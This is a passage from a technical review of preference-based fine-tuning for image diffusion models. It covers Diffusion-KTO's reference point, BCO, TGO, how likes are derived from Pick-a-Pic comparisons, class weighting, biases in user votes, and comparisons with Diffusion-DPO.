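$$\max\left(0,\; \frac1m\sum\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\right)$$

with no $\beta$, although the definition has one. The formula in the KTO paper also lacks a $\beta$, but there it does no harm, because the loss subtracts the reference point first and multiplies the difference by $\beta$ afterwards. Diffusion-KTO multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$ before subtracting. In the worked example from the derivation of the loss, the reference point was 0.4 and $\beta$ was 5,000. The formula as printed would give 0.00008 instead.

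This may be only a misprint, with the correct formula in the code. But if the code follows the printed formula, Diffusion-KTO in effect has a reference point of zero, and its good results do not come from the estimate. The experiments do not show which is the case, because Li and colleagues varied the labelling rule, the share of liked images, $\beta$ and the utility function, but not the reference point.

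*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) nevertheless applies the Diffusion-KTO loss to a model that generates robot movements, and likewise keeps the reference point from going below zero because it stands for a divergence, which cannot be negative.

### An exact value for each denoising step

Language models need a rough estimate because the divergence is an average over every possible answer. A single denoising step is much simpler. Both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance $s_t^2$, and the divergence between two such distributions depends only on the distance between their centres:

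$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s_t^2} = \frac{k_t}{2}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $k_t$ is the same step-dependent factor as in the log-ratio, and the second form follows from the formula for the centres. Training already computes both noise predictions for every image, so this reference point would need no mismatched pairs and no extra passes. It can't be negative, so it needs no clamp. Each noisy image gets its own value.

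Dropping $k_t$ as before and subtracting this reference point from the implicit reward gives a simple margin for a liked image:

$$\hat r - z_0 = \beta\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta)\cdot(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

The first bracket is the error that remains, and the second is the change training has made to the prediction. The margin is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction, so that moving the prediction further the same way would still reduce the error. Changes that don't reduce the error on this image increase the divergence without increasing the implicit reward, so they lower the margin.

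In the earlier example, training improved the mean denoising error from 0.1500 to 0.1496, giving an implicit reward of 1. If the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions is 0.0001, the reference point is $2{,}500 \times 0.0001 = 0.25$ and the margin is 0.75. If the model has changed more and the difference is 0.0006, the reference point is 1.5 and the margin is −0.5, so the same image counts as a loss.

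The closed form is well known. Ho and colleagues used it for the divergences in their training bound, where it replaces high-variance sampling estimates. *VGGRPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for video models, uses it to measure drift from the reference model at each step. The model predicts velocities, but the method adds fresh noise at every generation step, so the steps are Gaussian and the divergence is a multiple of $\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. However, both papers include the formula in the training objective and backpropagate through it. Using it as a fixed reference point in Diffusion-KTO would be a small experiment and appears to be untried.

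### Using the average of the batch

A different replacement comes from diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in the words over several steps. As with image models, nobody can compute the probability of a finished answer. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that probability with a lower bound, the ELBO, which is estimated by masking the answer at random and measuring how well the model restores it. The method, called ELBO-KTO, uses this bound in the KTO loss.

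Their reference point is the average implicit reward of the examples in the batch:

$$\hat b_0 = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat r_i$$

This reference point needs no extra computation, since training computes these rewards anyway. It uses each prompt's own answer, which Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately avoided doing, and it can be negative. As in KTO, no gradient flows through it.

Jindal and colleagues chose it mainly to reduce noise. Each implicit reward depends on which words happened to be masked, and passing a noisy number through a curved function changes the average result as well as its spread. They prove that the resulting bias in the loss is at most $\lambda\beta/4$ times the average of $\sqrt{\Psi}$, where $\lambda$ is the larger label weight and $\Psi$ is the variance that random masking adds to the margins. To reduce this variance further, they give each example several random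 maskings at different masking levels, four or eight in the experiments. They also use the same maskings for the trained and reference models, so much of the noise cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Diffusion-KTO can likewise give both models the same noisy image, but Li and colleagues' loss uses only one step per image at a time.

The paper also proves that, among baselines shared by the whole batch, the batch average gives the smallest possible $\Psi$. By the same lemma, adding any fixed constant to the average leaves $\Psi$ unchanged, so this result does not show that the average is the right reference point. The batch average becomes the only solution if the baseline must also have the right expected value, but the paper defines that value as the batch average without the noise.

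The experiments used versions of LLaDA-8B-Instruct tuned on kto-mix-14k, a dataset of about 13,500 labelled answers. GPT-4o mini compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's, and ties counted as half a win.

| β | Learning rate | Win rate without a baseline | Win rate with the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.46% | 64.80% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.63% | 65.90% |
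| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.40% | 64.73% |

A gain of 5 to 9 points in all three settings is the best evidence that a reference point can matter a great deal in a diffusion model. The experiment did not compare the batch average with KTO's mismatched pairs, so it shows only that the batch average is better than a reference point of zero for this model.

The method would not suit the tiny batches in Diffusion-KTO. With one liked image and one disliked image in a batch, both margins equal half the difference between the two implicit rewards. The two images would get the same weight, as in Diffusion-DPO, but without a shared prompt to make the comparison fair. The average also depends on the mix of labels. If four liked images each have an implicit reward of 1 and one disliked image has −1, the average is 0.6, so the liked images have margins of 0.4 and the disliked one has a margin of 1.6.

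### Binary Classifier Optimization and the midpoint

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) avoids this dependence on the mix. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) start from a classifier that predicts "like" with probability $\sigma(\hat r)$. Its standard loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$ for a liked example and $-\log\sigma(-\hat r)$ for a disliked one. This corresponds to the concave utility function $\log\sigma$ with a reference point of zero. They show that this loss is closely related to DPO.

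For any two numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v}) = 1+e^{-(u+v)}+e^{-u}+e^{-v} > 1+e^{-(u+v)}$$

Since $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(v) > -\log\sigma(u+v)$. Now let $u$ be the implicit reward of a preferred answer, $\hat r^w$, and $v$ be minus that of the rejected one, $-\hat r^l$:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r^w - \hat r^l) < -\log\sigma(\hat r^w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r^l)$$

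The left side is the DPO loss for the pair. The right side scores each answer separately, and training that lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The ceiling can be far too high. If the implicit rewards are 5 and 3, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the cross-entropy is 3.06, nearly all of it from the rejected answer, whose reward is above zero. Subtracting the same number $\delta$ from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the bound still holds. How loose it is depends on the two extra terms in the product:

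$$e^{-(\hat r^w-\delta)} + e^{\,\hat r^l-\delta}$$

Multiplying these terms together gives $e^{-(\hat r^w-\hat r^l)}$, which does not depend on $\delta$. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting the exponents equal gives

$$\delta = \frac{\hat r^w+\hat r^l}{2}$$

In the example, $\delta = 4$ and the cross-entropy falls to 0.63.

With unpaired data there is no $\hat r^w$ and $\hat r^l$ for the same prompt, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all liked examples and that of all disliked ones. The two averages count equally, so having four times as many likes as dislikes does not shift the midpoint. BCO keeps a moving average of the midpoint during training, which draws on many batches and would help where each batch is small. But because BCO uses one midpoint for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt, the derivation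 no longer guarantees the tightest bound for any particular prompt.

A midpoint also protects less well than a reference point of zero against the liked image becoming less probable. In the earlier example where training makes the model worse on both images, the implicit rewards are −1 and −3, so the midpoint is −2 and both margins are 1. Each image then gets a weight of 0.27, although the liked image has become less probable. With a reference point of zero, the same curve puts nearly all the weight on making the liked image more probable again. KTO's clamp has the same advantage, because a liked output can't count as a gain until it is more probable than under the reference model.

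Jung and colleagues tested the shift on two language models and two paired datasets, in which liked and disliked answers had the same prompts. It raised win rates over plain cross-entropy in all four cases and also beat DPO in two of them.

They then turned to data in which the prompts differ. If a model is good at writing and bad at programming, most likes will come from writing prompts and most dislikes from programming prompts. The bound assumes that both come from the same prompts, so BCO multiplies the loss for each disliked example by

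$$\frac{P(\text{like}\mid c)}{P(\text{dislike}\mid c)}$$

A small classifier estimates these probabilities from the prompt alone. In Lee and colleagues' data, 70% of the images for colour prompts were good, compared with 34% for counting prompts. With those shares, a dislike would have a weight of 2.33 on a colour prompt and 0.52 on a counting prompt, so a failure on the easier type of prompt would count about 4.5 times as much. This weighting corrects for some of the difference in baselines without estimating them, but it gives no extra weight to a rare success on a hard prompt.

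To imitate real feedback, the researchers labeled GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in UltraFeedback as liked if their helpfulness score was 5 and disliked if it was lower. They tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on these labels, then had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With the midpoint shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
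| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The prompt weights helped more than the shift. KTO failed to improve the same small model on two similar datasets made from the answers of two Llama 2 models. It did not fail this way on the larger Mistral-7B. These results suggest that differences between prompts are a problem for single-label training, at least for small language models. Jung and colleagues did not test image models.

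### Threshold-Guided Optimization

Threshold-Guided Optimization (TGO), by Bai and colleagues, applies to data in which each image has a score, such as a star rating or the output of an automatic scorer. It picks one threshold $\tau$ for the whole dataset, normally the median score, and counts images at or above it as liked and the rest as disliked. The threshold replaces $b(c)$ in the ideal rule.

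The loss is cross-entropy with a weight $w$ for each image:

$$L_{\text{TGO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(l\log\sigma(\hat r) + (1-l)\log\sigma(-\hat r)\big)\Big], \qquad w = 1+C\,|q-\tau|$$

Here $q$ is the image's score and $l$ is 1 for a liked image and 0 for a disliked one. The implicit reward $\hat r$ comes from denoising errors, as in Diffusion-KTO, and its own reference point is zero. The confidence weight $w$ makes images far from the threshold count for more, since their labels are less doubtful. With Bai and colleagues' value of $C = 5$, the weight rises from 1 at the threshold to 6 one point away. The effect depends heavily on the score's units. HPS v2.1 scores for Stable Diffusion average around 0.25, so a gap of 0.05 is substantial, but it would raise the weight only to 1.25.

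For the comparison with Diffusion-KTO, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic version 2, with each image's score based on how often it had won. The mean scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts were:

| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SFT | Diffusion-KTO | TGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.35 | 20.68 | 20.94 | 21.05 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.2469 | 0.2724 | 0.2814 | 0.2860 |
| CLIP | 26.84 | 27.04 | 27.48 | 27.62 |
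| ImageReward | 0.1131 | 0.5015 | 0.6381 | 0.6703 |
| Aesthetics | 5.33 | 5.53 | 5.51 | 5.55 |

TGO also beat Diffusion-KTO on all five scorers on each of the other two prompt sets. This consistency is encouraging, but the leads are small. In a separate test of different thresholds, what appears to be the same TGO setting scored 21.13 on PickScore and 5.63 on aesthetics on these prompts. The two sets of TGO results therefore differ by 0.08 on both scorers, which is close to TGO's lead over Diffusion-KTO in PickScore and twice its lead in aesthetics.

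The comparison also shows signs of mistakes. Two competing methods, AlignProp and DSPO, have exactly the same scores as the untrained model on two of the three prompt sets. Li and colleagues found that AlignProp lowered the same model's PickScore substantially, from 20.39 to 19.12, so Bai and colleagues may have evaluated the original model by accident. This does not directly affect the Diffusion-KTO column, but it makes the table less trustworthy.

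The comparison is weak evidence about the threshold, because the two methods seem to have learned from identical labels. Bai and colleagues describe a median split, yet it produced 237,530 liked images and 690,538 disliked ones, which is far from even. Li and colleagues have exactly the same two numbers, from counting an image as liked if it had won at least once. The difference between the methods must then come from the curve, the weights, the reference point or other training settings. The confidence weights may contribute, since images from the model with $C = 5$ beat those from a model with $C = 1$ in 59% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the scorer.

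A fairer test of the threshold used 10,000 prompts and automatic scores for images the model itself had generated. TGO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's ImageReward score from 0.14 to 0.35, while SFT on the liked images alone raised it to 0.23. On Meissonic, a model that fills in masked image tokens, TGO scored 0.937, barely better than SFT's 0.922. Neither test included Diffusion-KTO.

Bai and colleagues also compared TGO with a KTO baseline on Wan 1.3B, a video model. An automatic scorer gave the original model −2.09 overall, the KTO version −1.37 and the TGO version −1.18, with most of TGO's advantage in motion quality. The same scorer supplied the training scores, which favours any method that follows them closely. For FLUX, a larger and newer image model, they show sample pictures from TGO, Diffusion-KTO and two forms of SFT, and judge TGO's to be the best, but report no scores. These hand-picked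 examples are weak evidence that the results carry over to FLUX.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

The main weakness of a single threshold is that prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the reference model makes three images, equally often, for each of two prompts. For "a sunset over the sea", their rewards are 6, 7 and 8. For "seven green cats playing chess", they are 2, 3 and 4. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the scores equal the rewards exactly, with no noise. The baselines are then

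$$b(\text{sunset}) = \log\frac{e^6+e^7+e^8}{3}\approx 7.31, \qquad b(\text{cats}) = \log\frac{e^2+e^3+e^4}{3}\approx 3.31$$

The median of the six scores is 5, halfway between the two middle ones.

| Image | Score | Baseline | Ideal change in probability | TGO label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset A | 8 | 7.31 | 33% to 67% | Liked |
| Sunset B | 7 | 7.31 | 33% to 24% | Liked (wrong) |
| Sunset C | 6 | 7.31 | 33% to 9% | Liked (wrong) |
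| Cats A | 4 | 3.31 | 33% to 67% | Disliked (wrong) |
| Cats B | 3 | 3.31 | 33% to 24% | Disliked |
| Cats C | 2 | 3.31 | 33% to 9% | Disliked |

Half of the labels are wrong. The loss would reward making all three sunsets more probable, which is impossible if the model makes nothing else for that prompt. It would also reward making the model's best picture of the cats less probable. The confidence weights help a little, because most of the wrong labels are near the threshold. With $C = 5$, the three mislabelled images have weights of 6, 11 and 6, about 35% of the total.

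More data would not fix this. Bai and colleagues state a proposition that the share of wrong labels shrinks with the error in estimating $\tau$ and the noise in the scores. In this example both are zero, yet three of the six labels are wrong because the ideal baseline varies between prompts, which the proof does not account for. Elsewhere they acknowledge the practical problem and suggest separate thresholds for prompts when scores vary widely between them.

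Estimating such thresholds takes several scored images for each prompt. This is easy with an automatic scorer, since developers can generate as many images as they like. With human feedback, several ratings for the same prompt can usually be turned into pairs, and the baseline then cancels. Single labels are most useful when each prompt has only one image, which is also when its baseline is hardest to estimate. The best information available then may be the prompt's text, which BCO's classifier already uses to predict how often people like the results.

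## Making labels and balancing liked against disliked images

Diffusion-KTO learns from likes and dislikes on single images, but Li and colleagues trained it on Pick-a-Pic, which contains only comparisons between two images. To label each image, they counted it as liked if it had won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise. This gave 237,530 liked images and 690,538 disliked ones.

The numbers are so uneven because the winner of each round stayed on the screen, which let a few images collect many wins. The 851,293 decided comparisons that Wallace and colleagues used amount to about 3.6 wins per liked image. Most liked images probably lost in the end too. If all the labelled images came from these comparisons, and each left the screen after its first loss, 690,538 of the losses belong to disliked images and the other 160,755 to liked ones, which leaves about 77,000 liked images that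 never lost.

### How the rule misjudges images

Suppose someone types "a lighthouse at dawn", sees images A to E in that order, and always picks the better one. The second column shows each image's quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Image | Quality | Results | Liked if it ever won | Liked if it never lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Beat B, lost to C | Liked | Disliked |
| B | 3 | Lost to A | Disliked | Disliked |
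| C | 8 | Beat A, D and E | Liked | Liked |
| D | 7 | Lost to C | Disliked | Disliked |
| E | 6 | Lost to C | Disliked | Disliked |

Under Li and colleagues' rule, A is liked because it appeared early and was compared with a worse image, while D and E are disliked because they appeared after C. The stricter rule in the last column no longer ranks A above D and E, but it puts three quite different images in the same class as B.

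Li and colleagues also tried this stricter rule, which lowered the average PickScore. One likely reason is that it moves the 160,755 images that had won before losing into the disliked class, where they would make up about 19% of the images. "Never lost" can also mean little, since an image qualifies if it won once and the user then stopped. A shortage of liked images is a less likely explanation, because training at the usual settings draws only about 64,000 of them.

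Bai and colleagues varied the threshold for a like in TGO, using scores that they describe as aggregated win counts. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the tuned model's ImageReward score was 0.49 with the threshold at the 10th percentile, 0.68 at the 30th, 0.67 at the 50th, 0.38 at the 70th and 0.34 at the 90th. These results seem to favour a fairly lenient rule, but about 74% of the images have no wins, so with plain win counts the first four thresholds would all be zero and produce identical labels. Either the scores used for the thresholds were calculated another way, or the differences in ImageReward are noise between runs.

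For language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues split every pair separately, giving the winner one like and the loser one dislike. They call this "a naive assumption" and expect a more complex method to work better. Splitting the lighthouse pairs this way would at least preserve the number of times each image won. C would get three likes. A would get one like and one dislike, which would cancel out if likes and dislikes had equal weight and the reference point were zero. D and E would still be disliked.

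### What the labels keep from the pairs

Splitting the pairs into single labels keeps some of the benefit of collecting pairs. The first comparison for each prompt produces at least one liked image and one disliked image, however hard or easy the prompt is. Differences in difficulty between prompts make single labels hard to use, and this removes much of that difference from the labels before training starts. Ordinary thumbs-up clicks would not have this advantage, since a hard prompt might get only dislikes.

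Ethayarajh and colleagues checked for a similar advantage in text by keeping only one answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback, this lowered KTO's score from 53.5 to 50.0 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 49.9 on BBH. Both scores were still higher than DPO's on the full pairs. Li and colleagues did not run this test on Pick-a-Pic, where it would leave about 59,000 images. Their results therefore show that the loss works without pairs in the formula, but not that it works on data collected without pairs.

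Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, raise the related objection that if the disliked images happen to show mostly cats, the model may learn to avoid cats. They offer this as an example and did not measure it. The risk is limited in Pick-a-Pic, because a prompt about cats produces liked cats too. Some remains, because each extra round adds a new image that usually loses to the current favourite, so subjects for which people keep searching for a better image will have more dislikes per like.

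### Two ways to balance the classes

With almost three dislikes for every like, if training used all images equally, most examples would push the model away from disliked images. KTO corrects such imbalances with the weights $\lambda_D$ for liked examples and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ones. Diffusion-KTO instead samples a liked image with probability $\gamma = 0.8$ and a disliked one with probability 0.2, choosing at random within each class.

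The two methods have the same expected loss. Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of liked and disliked images, $N$ their total, and $\bar\ell_D$ and $\bar\ell_U$ the average unweighted losses in each class. Drawing all images equally and weighting them gives

$$\frac{\lambda_D n_D}{N}\,\bar\ell_D + \frac{\lambda_U n_U}{N}\,\bar\ell_U$$

while drawing by class gives

$$\gamma\,\bar\ell_D + (1-\gamma)\,\bar\ell_U$$

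These are equal if $\lambda_D = \gamma N/n_D$ and $\lambda_U = (1-\gamma)N/n_U$. For Diffusion-KTO, that means $\lambda_D \approx 3.13$ and $\lambda_U \approx 0.27$. One liked image therefore counts as much as

$$\frac{0.8/237{,}530}{0.2/690{,}538} \approx 11.6$$

disliked images, and the liked class as a whole has $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times the weight of the disliked class.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a much smaller imbalance. Their rule is

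$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

For example, with one liked answer for every ten disliked ones, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. The ratio in the middle equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the rule corresponds to a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.6.

| Setting on Pick-a-Pic | γ | Weight of liked class ÷ disliked class | Weight of one liked image ÷ one disliked image |
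|---|---|---|---|
| All images drawn equally | 0.26 | 0.34 | 1 |
| KTO's rule, lower end | 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| KTO's rule, upper end | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.8 | 4 | 11.6 |

In practice, training is noisier with weights than with drawing by class. If Li and colleagues had used weights, a batch of eight would have contained about two liked images, and these would have dominated the update. Drawing by class gives an average of 6.4 liked images per batch. The equivalence also assumes a fixed reference point. If training estimates the reference point from the batch, as in Diffusion-KTO, changing the mix of images can change the estimate.

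Drawing by class also leaves most of the disliked images unused. In 80,000 draws, training would use about 16,000 of them, or 2.3%.

### Testing the balance

Li and colleagues chose $\gamma$, like $\beta$, by average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, and got the best result with 80% liked images. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the balance for the Zephyr language model on UltraFeedback. Because they kept $\lambda_U$ at 1 and the data had equal numbers of liked and disliked answers, the ratio in their rule equals $\lambda_D$.

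| λ_D | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. Doubling the weight of liked answers lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points, and halving it lowered the BBH score by 22.1. When the researchers removed some answers from another mixture of datasets to create an imbalance, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, whichever class was smaller. The recommended range covers both findings, but it is a rule of thumb for language models and need not apply to images. Still, Diffusion-KTO's ratio of 4 is twice the largest in this table, and the difference needs an explanation.

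The labels may be part of the reason. Many disliked images in Pick-a-Pic are decent ones that were paired with a better image, so these dislikes deserve less weight than outright rejections. The loss may also contribute, because the denoising error on a disliked image can rise without limit, and a smaller weight slows that rise. If the first explanation is right, the best $\gamma$ for outright rejections would be lower than 0.8.

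### The reverse of loss aversion

Both methods worked best when liked examples counted at least as much as disliked ones. In prospect theory, by contrast, people weight losses more heavily than gains. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily, which would correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 0.31.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. Benchmarks that count how often one model's image beats another's support this, because a grotesque image loses only one comparison, the same as a slightly worse image. A user, however, may care much more about the grotesque one. Likes also give more guidance, since a liked image is an example to move towards, while a disliked image rules out only one of countless ways to make a bad picture.

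For some tasks, disliked examples should probably get more total weight than liked ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose this for preventing toxic output, where one failure can outweigh many good answers, but they did not test it.

The same could apply to sexual or otherwise unsafe images. Li and colleagues ran an automatic safety checker on their models' outputs, and training on Pick-a-Pic slightly increased the share it flagged:

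| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-KTO | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| HPS v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Diffusion-DPO, which gives the two images in a pair equal weight, shows a similar increase, so the high $\gamma$ is probably not the cause. More likely, some Pick-a-Pic users asked for unsafe images and liked them. In that case, lowering $\gamma$ would not help. A heavier weight on dislikes would make the model avoid unsafe images only if developers first labeled them as disliked, whatever the users chose.

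### How close this comes to supervised fine-tuning

If $\gamma$ were 1, Diffusion-KTO would train on liked images alone, like SFT. To see how close 0.8 comes, let $g_D$ be the average gradient of the denoising error over liked images and $g_U$ the average over disliked ones. At the start of training every margin is zero, so every image has the same slope, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to

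$$\gamma\,g_D - (1-\gamma)\,g_U = (2\gamma-1)\,g_D + (1-\gamma)\,(g_D-g_U)$$

The first term on the right is SFT, and the second is the contrast between liked and disliked images that also drives Diffusion-DPO. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the SFT term disappears. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the gradient is $0.6\,g_D + 0.2\,(g_D - g_U)$, so SFT has three times the coefficient of the contrast. SFT's share of the gradient may be even larger than that, because liked and disliked images have much in common and their gradients partly cancel in the contrast.

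The SFT term is especially useful on this dataset. According to Kirstain and colleagues, the images in Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may improve just by imitating these images, whatever their labels, and pushing it away from the disliked ones may also push it away from better generators. This would favour a high $\gamma$, while a newer model, which has less to learn from these images, would need a lower one. Li and colleagues used the same $\gamma$ for Stable Diffusion 2.1 without testing others.

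Scores from Bai and colleagues are consistent with a mixture of SFT and contrast. The table gives each method's gain over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Scorer | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.33 | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| HPS v2.1 | +0.026 | +0.013 | +0.035 |
| CLIP | +0.20 | +0.61 | +0.64 |
| ImageReward | +0.39 | +0.23 | +0.53 |
| Aesthetics | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.18 |

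SFT improves the aesthetics score slightly more than Diffusion-KTO does, and improves HPS v2.1 and ImageReward about three quarters as much. It raises the CLIP score much less than Diffusion-KTO, which raises it about as much as Diffusion-DPO does. The dislikes therefore seem to help mainly with matching the prompt. But on HPS v2 prompts, Diffusion-KTO raised the CLIP score by 1.12, while Diffusion-DPO raised it by 0.41 and SFT lowered it slightly, so treating Diffusion-KTO as a simple mixture of the other two does not fully explain its results. The three models also had different training settings.

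Diffusion-KTO becomes less like SFT as training goes on, because liked images lose influence once their margins are high, while SFT keeps fitting them. $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO on liked answers alone, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks with $\beta = 0.01$, almost the same as SFT's 29.7, and 31.1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

SFT also depends heavily on which images count as liked. Wu, Ruan and colleagues ranked the Pick-a-Pic training images by HPS v2 score and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on just the top 500. They compared this model with their own method, which uses the same 500 images as good examples and the model's own outputs as bad ones. On ImageReward, their method beat the SFT model 58% of the time and the released Diffusion-KTO model 67% of the time. The SFT model also did better against their method than Diffusion-KTO did on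 PickScore and aesthetics, but worse on CLIP. These results suggest that a small, carefully chosen set of liked images can rival hundreds of thousands of crude labels, at least when automatic scorers are used both to select the images and for much of the evaluation.

### Who votes

Pick-a-Pic users had to make a choice to see the next image, so nearly everyone voted in every round. Kirstain and colleagues also made people log in, limited how many judgements each person could make, and banned those who answered unreasonably fast. Most people ignore a thumbs-up button, and it has few of these safeguards.

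The clearest evidence on missing votes comes from text assistants. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) observe that people tend to vote when something delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. In one deployed system they cite, 34% of votes were positive, but an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. If both numbers are right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from a statistical correction, so it is less certain than the 34%.

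A surplus of dislikes alone matters little, because $\gamma$ fixes the overall balance, but differences in voting habits between image subjects cause problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 portraits and 1,000 landscapes, and 80% of each are satisfactory. Satisfied users vote 5% of the time. Dissatisfied users also vote 5% of the time on landscapes, but 50% of the time on portraits, because mangled faces upset them.

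| Subject | Likes | Dislikes | Share of all likes | Share of all dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 40 | 100 | 50% | 91% |
| Landscapes | 40 | 10 | 50% | 9% |

With $\gamma = 0.5$, portraits have 25% of the total weight as liked images and 45% as disliked ones, so training pushes the model away from portraits overall, even though they are as good as the landscapes. This is the cat problem again, with no matched prompts in the labels to limit it. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the shares are 40% and 18%, so a high $\gamma$ offers some protection.

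BCO's prompt weights would do better. They multiply each dislike by the ratio of likes to dislikes for that kind of prompt, which is 0.4 for portraits and 4 for landscapes. For each subject, the likes and dislikes then both have a total weight of 40. Developers can use this method without knowing why people voted as they did.

Estimating true quality is harder. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased votes on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw share of positive votes was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough prior knowledge of how often people give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down. Without this knowledge, every version of the method was wrong by 22 to 33 points, because votes alone don't show whether a low share of likes comes from poor answers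 or from satisfied people who don't vote.

Selective voting may help training, because if people vote mostly on very good and very bad images, the labels should be clearer than those from close comparisons. TGO's confidence weights are designed to favour such images.

### What attracts a like

Even a sincere like may have little to do with how well the model performed. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), participants tended to rate images with more attractive faces as better, even when those images were equally or less faithful. The researchers traced this bias into automatic scorers, leaderboards and models tuned on preferences. The bias affects comparisons as well as single labels, but single labels also let portraits gain over landscapes. Comparisons mostly avoid this second problem because two images made from the same prompt usually both contain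 a face or both lack one.

Public like counts follow subject matter too. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) modelled the number of likes on CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated images, from features of the prompts. Feminine subjects were the strongest predictor of likes, ahead of any measure of originality. A model trained to prefer the most-liked images on such a site could learn to add women to pictures even when the prompt doesn't call for them. An image may also have no likes because few people saw it.

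Where an image appears on the page affects how likely people are to look at it. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimates this effect for the grid of offers on Viator, a travel website. The top-left position had the highest chance of attention, and the drop from the first column to the second was steeper than from the third to the fourth. In the third row, which people usually reach by scrolling, the difference between left and right almost disappeared. The estimates rely on a language model's relevance scores, not on eye tracking.

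Position can also sway people who do look at everything. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the images most similar to a reference image from a randomly ordered display, and they favoured those placed closer to the reference. The researchers think this happened mainly when no option seemed better than the others. Random order lets such errors average out over many reviewers. Pick-a-Pic always showed the previous winner with a new image, so the order was not random in this sense. People might favour the new image for its novelty or the familiar one out of habit, and either effect would change how many images ended up with a like. On a website that shows popular images first, early likes bring more viewers and so more likes. Developers can correct for this only if they record which images each person saw.

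## Measured comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-KTO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO in most published tests. However, nearly all of these tests used the same two trained models, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images (SFT) often did about as well as Diffusion-KTO. When both methods started from an SFT model, Diffusion-DPO scored slightly higher.

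### The original win rates

Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-KTO with each competing model by win rate. For every prompt, they generated five images with each model, rated them with an automatic scorer, and counted a win for the model whose median image scored higher. The prompts came from the Pick-a-Pic test set, HPS v2 and PartiPrompts, a general benchmark.

They used the officially released checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) for Diffusion-DPO and a released checkpoint for AlignProp, which trains a model by passing a scorer's reward back through the denoising steps. They trained the other two comparison models themselves, one with SFT on the preferred images and one with conditional SFT, which adds "good image" or "bad image" to each prompt during training and so also learns from single labels.

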